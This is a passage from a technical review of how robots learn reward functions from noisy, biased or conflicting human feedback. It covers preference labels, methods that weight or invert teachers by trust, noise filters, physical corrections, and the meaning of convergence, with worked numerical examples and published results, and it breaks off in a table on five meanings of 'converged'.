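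Lee and colleagues' mistake teacher makes this kind of error, with ε = 0.1. The random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for are equivalent to ε = 0.05, because half of them are correct by chance.

### Errors that more answers can't correct

The myopic teacher, which gives more weight to the end of each clip, makes a different kind of error. In one ten-step clip, the arm earns no reward for five steps and then 1 per step, for a total of 5. In another, it earns 1.2 per step for five steps and then nothing, for a total of 6. If each step back from the end multiplies the weight by 0.9, the first clip is worth about 4.1 to the myopic teacher and the second about 2.9. A teacher who follows these weights picks the worse clip every time someone asks.

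Lee and colleagues' stochastic teacher falls in between. It errs more often when two clips are close in quality, but for any pair it picks the better clip more than half the time, so a robot can still learn the right order from enough answers.

A low error rate across a whole dataset can hide errors that don't average out. Suppose the arm blocks the camera's view of the button in a tenth of all comparisons, and people get 70% of those wrong but only 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is only 8.8%. But for the blocked views, a true preference of 0.9 is recorded as 0.9 + 0.7 − 1.26 = 0.34, so the majority favours the wrong press. Collecting more answers only makes the learner more confident in the wrong preference. Training the policy may then make the error worse, because the policy moves towards behaviour that the reward model scores too highly.

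### Policy shaping: weighting labels by reliability

In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed an early rule for weighting feedback by its reliability. They treat "right" or "wrong" as a statement about whether an action is the best one, instead of turning it into a reward. The teacher is supposed to know the best action, but each label that reaches the robot is correct only with probability C, which they call the consistency of the feedback. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, then

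P(action is optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

At C = 0.8, three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 0.985. At C = 0.55, the same difference gives only about 0.65, and reaching 0.985 takes a difference of 21. At C = 0.5, the result is always 0.5, so the robot ignores the teacher.

Because only the difference between the counts matters, three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones have the same effect as 13 "right" and 10 "wrong". Yet a teacher who gives 10 contradictory labels out of 23 is probably not 80% consistent. The formula can't account for this because C is fixed in advance.

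The robot also learns from the task's own reward and combines the two sources by multiplying their probabilities. Griffith and colleagues assume for this step that each state has only one best action. Suppose the robot's experience gives the straight press a 30% chance of being best and the detour 70%, and the straight press has a Δ of 3. With C = 0.8, the combined probability for the straight press is 96%. With C = 0.55, it is 44%, so the robot still slightly favours the detour.

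The researchers tested the rule on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher. When every label was correct, policy shaping learned faster than three methods that turned feedback into rewards or values. When only 55% of labels were correct, all three methods did worse in Pac-Man than a learner without any feedback, while policy shaping did about as well as that learner. But with 80% of labels correct and feedback on half of the actions, one of the three methods did better than policy shaping in Pac-Man.

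In another test, the feedback's true consistency was 0.8, but the robot assumed a different value. Assuming 0.55 made the feedback almost useless. Assuming 1.0 happened to speed up learning in these two games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that assuming too high a value can produce a bad policy when feedback is rare.

### What happens when the standard moves

The count Δ covers the robot's whole life, which limits the effect of random errors but makes the robot slow to adjust when the teacher's standard drifts. Suppose a teacher approves a slightly crooked press 20 times, then raises their standard and rejects it from then on. After five rejections, Δ is still 15. At C = 0.8, the formula gives odds of about a billion to one that the crooked press is right. The teacher has to reject it 20 times in total to bring the odds back to even.

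The robot could let old labels fade, for instance by multiplying the count by 0.9 before adding each new label. Six rejections are then enough. But fading also limits how sure the robot can become. When an action really is best, a teacher with a consistency of 0.55 gives on average only 0.1 more "right" than "wrong" per label, so the fading count settles around 1 and noise often pushes it below zero. With the same teacher, a count that never fades would eventually make the robot nearly certain.

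Griffith and colleagues suggest estimating C during learning because a fixed value may not suit real people, but this doesn't solve the problem by itself. Twenty approvals followed by 20 rejections look like a consistency of 0.5, so the robot would ignore a teacher whose every label was correct when given.

### REPaIR: checking feedback against the task's reward

Using a single value of C also means assuming that a teacher is equally reliable in every situation. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz drop this assumption in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*. A person who doesn't know how far a robot's joints can bend, for example, may give good advice in the middle of the workspace and bad advice near its edges.

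Their method, REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), needs a correct reward for the task as an outside check. The reward can be sparse, such as 100 points for grasping a cup. After each attempt, REPaIR does the following:

1. For every move and the feedback it received, record the highest total reward of any attempt that included them.
2. Rescale these totals so that the lowest on record becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This is the trust in praise for that move. The trust in criticism is 1 minus the same number.
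3. Keep the feedback if the trust is above an upper threshold, invert it if the trust is below a lower one, and discard it otherwise.

Suppose an attempt's total can range from −20 to 100. A camera system criticizes a move to the left, but an attempt that included the move earned 94. The rescaled total is 114/120 = 0.95, so the trust in the criticism is 0.05. This meets the lower threshold of 0.05 that the researchers used for policy shaping in simulation, so REPaIR turns the criticism into praise.

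The rule assigns credit crudely. If one attempt succeeds, the rule treats every move in it as acceptable, including useless ones. Later failures don't change this because REPaIR keeps only the highest total.

A simulated robot had to place six objects in two bins, and the researchers varied the share of states with correct feedback from 0% to 100%. They compared policy shaping with REPaIR at a single trust setting against ordinary policy shaping at ten different settings. When feedback was correct in 40% of states, the version with REPaIR beat all ten. At the other levels, it beat five or six of them. For two versions of TAMER, REPaIR often made learning worse when the feedback was perfect, because it discarded or inverted some correct labels.

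The physical test used a Kinova arm that moved above a table on a four-by-four grid and tried to grasp a cup. An object detector, not a person, gave positive feedback for moves towards the cup, but the gripper completely blocked the detector's view of the cup in a quarter of the positions and partly blocked it in another eighth. Over 40 attempts, the area under the learning curve averaged 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 with policy shaping at C = 0.8, and 1,027 with policy shaping at C = 0.2. With five runs of each, the differences weren't significant (p = 0.44), so the test shows that REPaIR can run on a real robot but not that it improves learning.

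Unlike averaging, REPaIR can correct errors tied to particular situations, but only because it has a trustworthy reward to check the teacher's feedback against. A task like scrambling an egg has no such reward.

### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a teacher

Without a known reward, a robot can still compare teachers with one another. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each teacher k a trust value αₖ and learn it together with the reward model. They add it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

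P(teacher k prefers clip 1) = σ(αₖ × (R₁ − R₂))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, and αₖ = 1 gives the ordinary formula. If a clean press scores one point more than a crooked one, a teacher with a trust of 1 should choose the clean press 73% of the time, a teacher with a trust of 0 half the time, and a teacher with a trust of −1 27% of the time. The method, TriTrust-PBRL, therefore treats the third teacher's vote for the crooked press as evidence for the clean one.

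A teacher's trust changes in proportion to the reward gap times the prediction error. Suppose a teacher has a trust of 1 but answers at random. When they choose the clean press, their trust rises by 0.27 times the learning rate, and when they choose the crooked one, it falls by 0.73 times the learning rate. On average it falls until it is near zero. If a teacher consistently disagrees with the reward model, their trust falls below zero.

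This is circular, because the robot judges teachers by the reward model and learns the reward model from the teachers. If every reward and every trust value changes sign, their products stay the same and the formula fits the answers equally well. A robot could therefore learn to avoid the button and treat all its honest teachers as giving reversed answers.

Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by setting all rewards to zero at the start and giving all teachers equal trust, so that the first update is in effect a vote. They tested it with four simulated teachers, running each combination 200 times:

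| Teachers | Right direction, rewards start at zero | Right direction, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

The zero start follows the majority of teachers, even when the majority is wrong. Across every possible combination of ten teachers, it found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal.

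To keep learning stable, the method also divides all trust values by the largest, which limits each teacher's influence, and gives less weight to teachers with low trust values when it trains the reward model.

The researchers then trained policies on simulated robots, with each teacher labelling different pairs of clips. In one task, an arm had to sweep an object into place, and one of four teachers always gave reversed answers. TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a learner that received the true reward. RIME, which looks for individual wrong labels, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. PEBBLE, a common preference learner that treats all labels alike, had a success rate close to zero. When the fourth teacher answered at random instead, every method learned and the gap narrowed.

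A teacher whose answers are reliably reversed can be more useful than one who answers at random. With 500 comparisons on a walking task, feedback from two reliable teachers, two random ones and one reversed one led to a score of 533. Replacing the reversed teacher with a third random one lowered the score to 263. By 3,000 comparisons, this kind of advantage had disappeared.

This tests the method well on the case it was built for, but less well on real teachers. Few people reverse every answer, though someone who has mixed up the buttons might. When a simulated teacher reversed only some answers, the method mostly reduced that teacher's weight instead of inverting it. The single trust value also can't describe a teacher who is right about speed and wrong about force, or one whose standard has changed. Hosseini and colleagues point out that *RIME* was designed for a different problem.

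### Error or a different wish?

A trust value of −1 fits someone who has mixed up the buttons, but it also fits someone who wants the opposite of what everyone else wants. The two can give identical comparisons, so no calculation on the comparisons alone can tell them apart. Inverting the answers recovers good information from the person who mixed up the buttons, but it uses the other person's answers as evidence against what they want. Hosseini and colleagues raise this danger and say that inversion is appropriate only if the teachers share a goal.

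When there is a single right answer, an outside fact can show whether to trust the feedback. For example, if a teacher prefers presses that miss the button, checking whether the robot pressed the button shows that the preference is wrong. When there is no single right answer, the simplest check is to ask the teacher.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to preserve different criteria within one reward model. The system has four sets of scoring rules, called experts, and a router that weights them based on the whole clip. If two experts score a fast, jerky press at 6 and 2, and their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the press scores 5. A penalty during training discourages the router from always favoring the same expert. Without it, one expert dominated within 1,000 passes through the data.

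They trained the system on crowdsourced comparisons and used its rewards to train policies from recorded data. The table gives average scores on six simulated locomotion tasks, with labels from 100 people, and average success rates on five manipulation tasks, with labels from ten.

| Reward model | Locomotion score | Manipulation success |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model that scores each step separately | 60.7 | 62.7% |
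| Version of *RIME* for recorded data | 67.3 | 62.5% |
| PrefMoE with only one expert | 77.4 | 73.4% |
| PrefMoE with four experts | 84.3 | 74.6% |

Most of the improvement over the simple model comes from processing whole sequences, which the one-expert version also does. Adding more experts gained 6.9 points in locomotion but little in manipulation. On a door-opening task, the multi-expert version did worse than the one-expert version, at 74.7% compared with 80.8%.

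PrefMoE's router takes only the clip as input, not the identity of the person who judged it. When two people disagree about the same pair of clips, the model uses the same weights and predicts the same answer for both. The mixture can therefore apply different criteria to different kinds of behaviour, but it can't represent two people who want different things from the same behaviour. It still produces one reward function and one policy for everybody.

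The extra experts also make the model larger, which might explain some of the gain. The best evidence that size isn't the whole explanation is a test in which Yuan and colleagues varied the number of people but kept the number of comparisons fixed. With ten people, four experts did hardly better than one, but with 100 people the gap was much wider.

If people really want different things, a robot can give them different policies. The obvious approach is to train one for each user, but each user provides few labels. There is also a practical obstacle. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be hard to repeat for every customer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, therefore sort users into a few groups and learn a representative reward for each.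 Their method, PREC, works as follows:

1. Train a network on everyone's recorded movements to predict how the robot's state will change. This stage uses no human labels, so wrong labels can't affect it.
2. Give each group its own reward model, and calculate how well each model explains each user's "good" and "bad" labels.
3. Assign each user to the group whose model explains their labels best.
4. Retrain each group's model on its members' labels, giving everyone else's labels a small weight so that a tiny group doesn't learn from too little data.
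5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train one policy for each group.

Suppose one group's model assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 to a user's three labels, and another group's model assigns 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.504 and 0.06. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user belongs to the first group is 89%.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 simulated users who weighted three qualities differently, such as stability, steady direction and speed. Each user labelled 50 or 100 clips. They measured average satisfaction, the satisfaction of the worst-off 30%, and a measure that penalizes inequality. With three or five groups and no label errors, PREC beat both a single shared policy and individual policies on all three measures, for all four simulated robots. This advantage largely held when the researchers altered 16% and then 28% of the labels.

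Individual policies did worse because 50 labels are too few to learn what a person wants. That disadvantage should shrink with enough labels from each user. Unlike TriTrust-PBRL, PREC assumes that people whose answers are reversed want the opposite behavior. If enough users mix up the buttons, PREC could put them in a group of their own and train a policy that does the opposite of what they want. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real users, who may not fall into distinct groups.

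### When noise filters do worse

Methods for finding wrong labels usually rely on the reward model's predictions. *RIME* keeps labels that fit the predictions and flips those that strongly contradict them. Yuan and colleagues' adaptation of it for recorded data temporarily flips a label if the reward model assigned it a probability below 1 in 1,000.

Distrusting labels that contradict the model's predictions works well if the errors are random. If the model has learned from mostly correct labels that the clean press has a 99% chance of winning, a flipped label stands out. But if the model gives the clean press a 52% chance, a wrong label is hardly less likely than a right one. And if people consistently make the same mistake about one kind of press, the model learns to predict the mistake, so the correct labels look suspicious.

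Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested *RIME* with errors like these. Their simulated teachers all made the same number of mistakes, but on different comparisons. The table gives the average score that a simulated running robot reached with *RIME*:

| Where the errors fall | 10% errors | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
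| At random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| On clips with similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| On clips that differ in motor force | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
| On close calls for the reward model | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| On similar clips that are also close calls | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

These scores are averages of five runs that often differed by 100 points or more, so the small gaps mean little. The collapses at 30% and 40% are much clearer. Results differed for other robots. For a walking robot with 30% errors, *RIME* scored 625 when the errors depended on motor force and 363 when they were random, perhaps because a filter can learn to spot errors that share an obvious feature.

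The close-call teacher also makes more errors on the closest pairs than a confused person would. It gets every one of them wrong, while someone who can't tell two clips apart will guess and be right half the time.

The researchers then compared *RIME* with three preference learners that have no noise filter. They report that *RIME* failed to be consistently the best in 94% of cases for the running robot, 63% for the walking robot and 56% for a four-legged one. If the four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so the filter looks like a poor choice for the running robot, but the results for the other two are mixed. Among the unfiltered methods, the one that used its own predictions to create extra labels often did worst, probably because it multiplied the teacher's mistakes.

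Filtering can also hurt performance when the labels are good. Yuan and colleagues found that their version of *RIME* did worse than the simple reward model on three of the five manipulation tasks. They suggest that it discarded hard but informative comparisons.

Errors that depend on the behaviour being judged can do less harm than random ones. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model to judge pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. It got 45.8% of comparisons wrong, yet the learner scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. The wrong answers were mostly about nearly identical pictures, where a mistake does little harm. With a larger model, which got only 7% wrong, random errors did less harm (−22 against −158), but the researchers ran this comparison only once. All the feedback came from scripts or AI models, so the study doesn't show which of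 these error patterns people produce.

A learner can also pool its labels instead of judging each one separately. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, put the winning clip from every comparison in one pile and the losing clip in another. A network learns a summary of each pile, and the robot earns reward for behaving like the winners. A few clips in the wrong pile barely change the summary. In tests on recorded data, performance stayed stable when the researchers flipped up to 20% of labels, while rival methods lost up to 73% of their score on some datasets. When they flipped 40%, every method got worse. However, the flips were random. If people consistently prefer the wrong kind of press, most of those presses end up in the winners' pile.

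### When people contradict the task's reward most of the time

All of these simulations measure errors against a reward that the researchers wrote. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same measurement on real people's comparisons of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The people's choices contradicted the task's reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. Yang, Hsu and colleagues call these contradictions noise and conclude that label quality limits how well their method can do.

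As people answer more carelessly, their expected rate of disagreement with any standard approaches 50% but does not exceed it. A small sample can still go above 50% by chance. In a set of 100 comparisons, pure guessing would produce 60 or more contradictions about 3% of the time, and 55 or more about 18% of the time. In a much larger set, a rate of 55% or 60% would point to a systematic cause.

The rate at which people's judgements disagreed with the reward doesn't show which was wrong. The reward may be a poor measure of progress over a short clip, or people may have made the same mistake about what they saw.

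The trained policies' scores add to the doubt about whether the reward is the right standard for judging labels. If it were, and 60% of labels contradicted it at random, most labels would be wrong and a learner should pick up the opposite of the task. Yet Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 on the first dataset and 89.0 on the second, while a rival method scored 4.5 and 14.4. When they flipped labels at random for a simulated four-legged robot, all the methods they compared got worse as the error rate approached 50%.

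The good scores don't prove that the labels were right either. For the pen tasks, the method also learned to imitate the recorded movements, which may account for much of its skill. Retraining it with shuffled labels would show how much the people's choices contributed. Showing the same people the same clips twice would help distinguish guessing from a stable criterion, and asking them what they were looking for might reveal that criterion.

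## Learning from physical corrections that are noisy or biased

People who correct a robot arm by pushing it may push too hard, or shift parts of the motion they were happy with. They also expect the rest of the same movement to improve, so the robot has to learn immediately and can't first collect hundreds of labels to average out the errors.

### From a push to a set of weights

Suppose an arm carrying a cup across a table passes too close to a pitcher of water. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe what the person wants as a weighted sum:

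R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is a complete motion from start to finish. Each Φ measures one feature of the motion, such as the cup's distance from the pitcher or its closeness to the table, and each θ is the weight that the person gives to that feature. The robot knows the features in advance but has to learn the weights:

1. Plan the best motion under the current weights, ξᵣ, and follow it, giving way to pushes like a spring.
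2. When the person pushes, bend the planned motion at that point. Neighbouring points move along with it, and the start and end stay fixed. The result is the corrected motion, ξₕ.
3. Compare the features of the two motions and update the weights: θ ← θ + α × (Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)).
4. Plan a new motion with the new weights and carry on.

The third step assumes that the corrected motion should have a higher reward than the planned one. The update changes each weight in proportion to the difference in its feature between the two motions. This follows the gradient of the gap between their rewards, so the gap grows as fast as possible.

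Suppose the planned motion scores 0.3 for distance from the pitcher and 0.5 for closeness to the table, and the corrected motion scores 0.7 and 0.4. With a step size of α = 0.5, the weight on distance from the pitcher rises by 0.2 and the weight on closeness to the table falls by 0.05. The arm then keeps the cup farther from the pitcher without another push.

Losey and colleagues asked ten people to correct a robot that learned in this way and one that yielded to each push and then returned to its original path. People used significantly less force on the learning robot and spent less time correcting it, but they did not find it more predictable.

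### Pushes that are too strong

The size of the update depends on how far the person moves the arm, so updates shrink only if the person moves it less as the robot improves. In TAMER, by contrast, updates shrink as the predicted rating approaches the person's actual rating.

Suppose the right weight for distance from the pitcher is 1 and the robot starts at 0. Each time, the person pushes in the right direction but too hard by the same factor.

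| Strength of push | Weight at the start and after each of four pushes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times too strong | 0, 1.5, 0.75, 1.13, 0.94 | Swings, then settles |
| 2 times too strong | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 | Swings forever |
| 2.5 times too strong | 0, 2.5, −1.25, 4.38, −4.06 | Swings more each time |

If the weight on avoiding the pitcher is above 1, the robot keeps the cup too far away, and if the weight is negative, the robot moves the cup towards the pitcher. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in a robot that alternates between avoiding and approaching a pitcher because the person keeps overcorrecting.

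Halving α would make a push that is 2.5 times too strong act like one that is 1.25 times too strong, so the weight would settle. But a well-judged push would then close only half of the gap. This is a version of the trade-off between lag and noise, which is harder to avoid here because the person may make only a few corrections.

### Updating one weight at a time

In the pitcher example, the table weight fell by accident, which Losey and colleagues call unintended learning. Their remedy is to update only the weight whose feature changed most. Distance from the pitcher changed by 0.4 and closeness to the table by 0.1, so the robot would not change the table weight.

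In one simulation, a person wanted a cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. A robot that updated all its weights at once learned that distance from the person mattered, and the person had to undo this. The person corrected that robot during 5.24 timesteps on average, compared with 3.56 for a robot that updated one weight at a time. When the simulated person made no errors, the two methods performed identically.

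The researchers then asked 12 people to correct a real robot arm. In one task it carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The table compares updating one weight at a time with updating all of them.

| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | Better |
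| Height in the final motion | Worse | Better |
| Cup angle in the final motion | Better | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

The worse result for height shows a drawback of updating one weight at a time. If a push meant to lower the cup changes its tilt more than its height, the robot learns about the tilt and ignores the height. The method also made no significant difference to how long or how hard people pushed. Participants knew which method the robot was using, so some may have adapted their pushes to it.

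### Ignoring pushes that fit no known feature

A person may also push because of something the robot has no feature for. For this case, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its features explain what the person did. They model the probability of a human action as proportional to

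exp(−β × cost)

where the cost depends on the weights. If β is 0, the person is acting at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the action with the lowest cost. The robot estimates β together with the weights. If every possible set of weights makes the push look random, the robot can discard the push or ask what the person meant.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with complete demonstrations of moving a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When a real person imperfectly demonstrated keeping the cup near the table, the robot inferred the right weights and a moderately high β. It then received a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person's body, for which it had no feature. Its belief spread almost evenly across all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values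 of β.

It is hard for a robot to tell an unknown preference from a clumsy push. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may mistake an unknown preference for a slightly noisy version of a known one, especially if it has many features to choose from. Conversely, Mehta and colleagues point out that a robot using this method may learn nothing from someone whose pushes are very noisy, because it ignores almost all of them.

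### Which pushes bring the robot closer

Mehta and colleagues use the whole push and change the update so that more pushes help the robot learn. They first work out which pushes already help.

Let θ* be the weights the person has in mind, and let e = θ* − θ be the robot's error. A push changes θ by αg, where g is the direction and size of the update. The new error is e − αg, and its squared length is

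‖e − αg‖² = ‖e‖² − 2α(e·g) + α²‖g‖²

The estimate has moved closer if this is less than ‖e‖², which means that

α²‖g‖² − 2α(e·g) < 0

An update can reduce the error only if it points less than 90° away from the right direction, and longer steps must point closer to it. A step as long as the error itself helps only if it is within 60° of the right direction. A step half as long can be up to about 75° off.

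With a single weight and a step s = αg, the condition becomes s² − 2es < 0, which holds whenever the step goes in the right direction and is shorter than twice the error. If the error is 1, a step of 1.5 overshoots but leaves an error of only 0.5. A step of 2 leaves an error of the same size on the other side, which is why the weight in the second row of the earlier table swings back and forth forever.

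Mehta and colleagues call the set of pushes that meet this condition a basin of attraction. They present the condition as sufficient for convergence, but it covers only one push at a time. Even if every push meets it, the steps may shrink too quickly for the estimate to reach the goal. For example, if the error starts at 1 and the steps are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below 1/2, because the steps never add up to more than 1/2.

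### StROL's correction term

A robot can't check the condition while it works, because calculating e requires the weights it is trying to learn. StROL, which stands for Stabilized and Robust Online Learning, uses the condition beforehand, in simulation, to train a neural network. The network's output ĝ is a correction that the robot adds to the ordinary update:

g̃ = g + ĝ

Training repeats these steps:

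1. Draw a goal θ* from a prior, which is the designer's estimate of how likely each goal is. Also draw a position for the arm and a current estimate θ.
2. Calculate the push that would best teach this goal under the ordinary update.
3. Add the kind of error that the designer expects from people.
4. After collecting many examples, adjust the network to make the left side of the condition, with g̃ in place of g, as negative as possible in total.

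The left side also equals ‖e − αg̃‖² − ‖e‖², which is lowest when the update moves the estimate exactly to the goal. The network therefore learns to infer which goal the person meant to teach with a push and to move the estimate there. If a push could mean either of two goals, the best update moves the estimate toward their average, weighted by how likely each one is. StROL's advantage thus depends heavily on the prior.

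It also depends on the model of human error. In the arm experiments, the researchers trained the network with random errors of 25% of the strongest possible push and no bias. The errors had the same distribution however well the robot performed, although real people correct competent and incompetent robots differently.

To keep the network from overriding the person, StROL limits ĝ to at most the length of g. With one weight, the modified step is then between zero and twice the original, so StROL can shrink the update from a push that is too strong and enlarge the update from one that is too weak. It can cancel the update from a push in the wrong direction but can't reverse it. With several weights, it can also change the update's direction, but by less than 90°. If the person doesn't push, g is zero and the estimate doesn't change.

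The right limit on the correction is a matter of judgement. Mehta and colleagues warn that an unlimited correction could prevent people from teaching goals outside the prior, while a very small one would have little effect. They recommend giving the correction less influence when the prior or the model of human error is unreliable.

### Where the advantage disappears

The researchers simulated people correcting a robot arm near a cup and a plate. Under the prior, the person probably wanted the arm to reach one object and avoid the other. Each simulated person made corrections over five timesteps. The table gives average regret over 100 runs, as reported in the project's code repository, VT-Collab's *StROL RAL*.

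| Simulated person | Ordinary update | One weight at a time | Ignoring misfits | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors as in training | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| No errors | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 50% noise and 50% bias | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Goals that don't follow the prior | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

StROL did significantly better than the other methods when the person made larger errors than it was designed for, but the differences were not significant when the person's goals didn't follow the prior. Updating one weight at a time had lower regret than the ordinary update only when the person's errors were large.

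A wrong model of human error mattered more in a second simulation, where a robot car had to work out whether the driver behind it would change lanes. The repository lists the average error in the learned weights over 250 runs. Under training conditions, the error was 0.31 for StROL and 0.51 to 0.59 for the three other methods in the table. With 50% noise and 50% bias, StROL lost its advantage, with an error of 1.09 compared with 1.08 to 1.18 for the others.

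StROL also lost its advantage when the drivers' goals did not follow the prior. The repository lists StROL's error in this case as 0.10, but this is probably a misprint, because the other methods had errors of about 1 and Mehta and colleagues report no advantage.

When the researchers removed the ordinary update from StROL and let the network produce the whole update, average regret in the arm simulation rose from 0.001 to 3.69 under training conditions.

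VT-Collab also tested StROL without useful information about people's goals. The researchers trained it on evenly spread goals and people with a consistent bias of 25%, then tested it on people with the same bias and 25% noise. StROL had lower regret than every other method, so information about how people err can help a robot learn even without information about what they are likely to want.

In another of the repository's simulations, the person changed their goal midway, correcting the arm towards one goal for two timesteps and towards the other for the remaining three. VT-Collab reports that the person could convey their wishes more efficiently with StROL than with the other methods. This test favours StROL because both goals were in its prior. If every push moved the ordinary update by the same amount, two pushes one way and three the other would have a net effect of only one push towards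 the new goal. StROL has already learned where the new goal is and can take larger steps towards it. The simulation doesn't cover a slow drift or a change to a goal the designer hadn't thought of.

### When people give up

Mehta and colleagues then asked 12 people to correct a real robot arm carrying a cup near a plate and a pitcher. Each person taught three tasks with each of three methods, and the researchers erased what the robot had learned between trials. Before each task, the robot showed them the motion to teach. StROL's prior included the first two tasks but not the third, in which the arm had to keep the cup upright and move away from everything.

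| Method | Average regret | Average time spent correcting |
|---|---|---|
| One weight at a time | 4.90 | 2.50 s |
| Ignoring misfits | 2.42 | 2.22 s |
| StROL | 1.03 | 1.38 s |

StROL was significantly better on both measures, and participants found it more intuitive to teach. With the other two methods, some people spent a long time correcting the robot and still left it with high regret. Others gave up after a few corrections, so their correction time was short but regret was still high. A robot that treated the end of their pushes as approval would have wrongly concluded that it had learned the task.

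The study gives stronger evidence for StROL with a good prior than for StROL in general. StROL had trained on goals that matched two of the three tasks, and the other methods had no such training. The averages combine all three tasks, so they don't show whether StROL kept its lead on the unfamiliar one. The study also didn't include the ordinary update, so it can't show how much any of the three methods improved on the ordinary update with real people.

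### Comparing moments before and after a push

StROL learns from the strength and direction of a push but not from what the robot was doing before it. In November 2026, Wang used the robot's behaviour before and after each correction to train a function that estimates how good that behaviour is at each moment. The corrections came from people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

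Comparisons can tolerate some overcorrection. Suppose the arm plans to pass 10 cm from a pitcher, the person wants 30 cm, and their push moves it to 45 cm. The corrected motion is 15 cm off instead of 20, so it is still better than the plan. If the person dislikes errors in both directions equally, the comparison stays correct until the push moves the arm more than 50 cm from the pitcher. A push to that point moves the arm 40 cm, twice the original error, which is the same limit as in StROL's condition.

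Wang tested four ways of turning corrections into comparisons on two tasks. The first task was to infer where the person wanted the object, out of about 2,500 positions spaced 1 cm apart. The score for this task measures how far the model's probabilities were from a target distribution centred on the true position, with 0 for a perfect match. The second task was to predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. The results come from the runs Wang used to choose the models' settings.

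| Assumption | Mismatch in inferred goal | Error in predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected motion as a whole beats the planned one | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Each of 30 points on the corrected motion beats its counterpart on the planned one | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Behaviour gets steadily worse until the person steps in | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Behaviour improves to a peak, then gets worse | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

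A model combining the second and third assumptions did well on both tasks, though not significantly better than the stronger of its two parts on either. It did about as well on corrections from people who were not in its training data. When Wang shuffled the order of the estimated values before each correction, the combined model predicted timing less accurately, so it was using how the values changed over time, not just their size.

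The timing test was easier than the task a working robot would face. The model was given the person's true goal. Every recording also ended in a correction, so the model had to predict when the person would step in but not whether they would. Wang has not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even a perfectly judged physical correction can be ambiguous. When someone pulls a robot's arm away from a laptop with a cup beside it, the arm moves away from both objects, and the robot can't tell which one prompted the correction. In October 2026, *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* proposed keeping the robot's motion the same and letting the person move objects in a virtual scene until that motion becomes acceptable. If they move only the laptop, the cup and the robot's posture can't explain why the motion became acceptable.

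FERRET learns from sequences that start where an unwanted feature is strong and end where it is weak. For an edit, such a sequence shows the laptop moving out of the robot's way. The researchers compared three versions of FERRET with an earlier method that learns from the robot's movements, using three scenarios and five training runs for each number of sequences.

When a cup was beside the laptop, every version that learned from robot movements penalized the area near the cup as well, although only the laptop mattered. With edits, the version that used hand-written relations between the gripper and each object learned something close to the right rule. Two versions that learned these relations avoided too wide an area, and the earlier method failed to link the penalty to the laptop.

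In another scenario, the arm had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers used robot movements instead of edits and gave FERRET information about whether the cup was open. The two versions that learned relations on their own had almost no error for the closed cup. The earlier method didn't receive this information, so it learned the same rule for open and closed cups.

The researchers made all the sequences themselves, so these tests show that edits can resolve an ambiguity, but not how accurately other people would make those edits. If someone accidentally knocked the virtual cup while moving the laptop, the same ambiguity would return.

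## What convergence means, and when teaching can stop

When some of the people teaching Mehta and colleagues' robot arm gave up, its weights and planned motion stopped changing. The arm had converged by either measure, but its regret was still high.

### Five meanings of "converged"

Researchers use the word for at least five claims, and each can seem to hold while the robot is doing the wrong thing.

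| Claim | How the robot can still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The parameters have stopped moving | The step size shrank too quickly |
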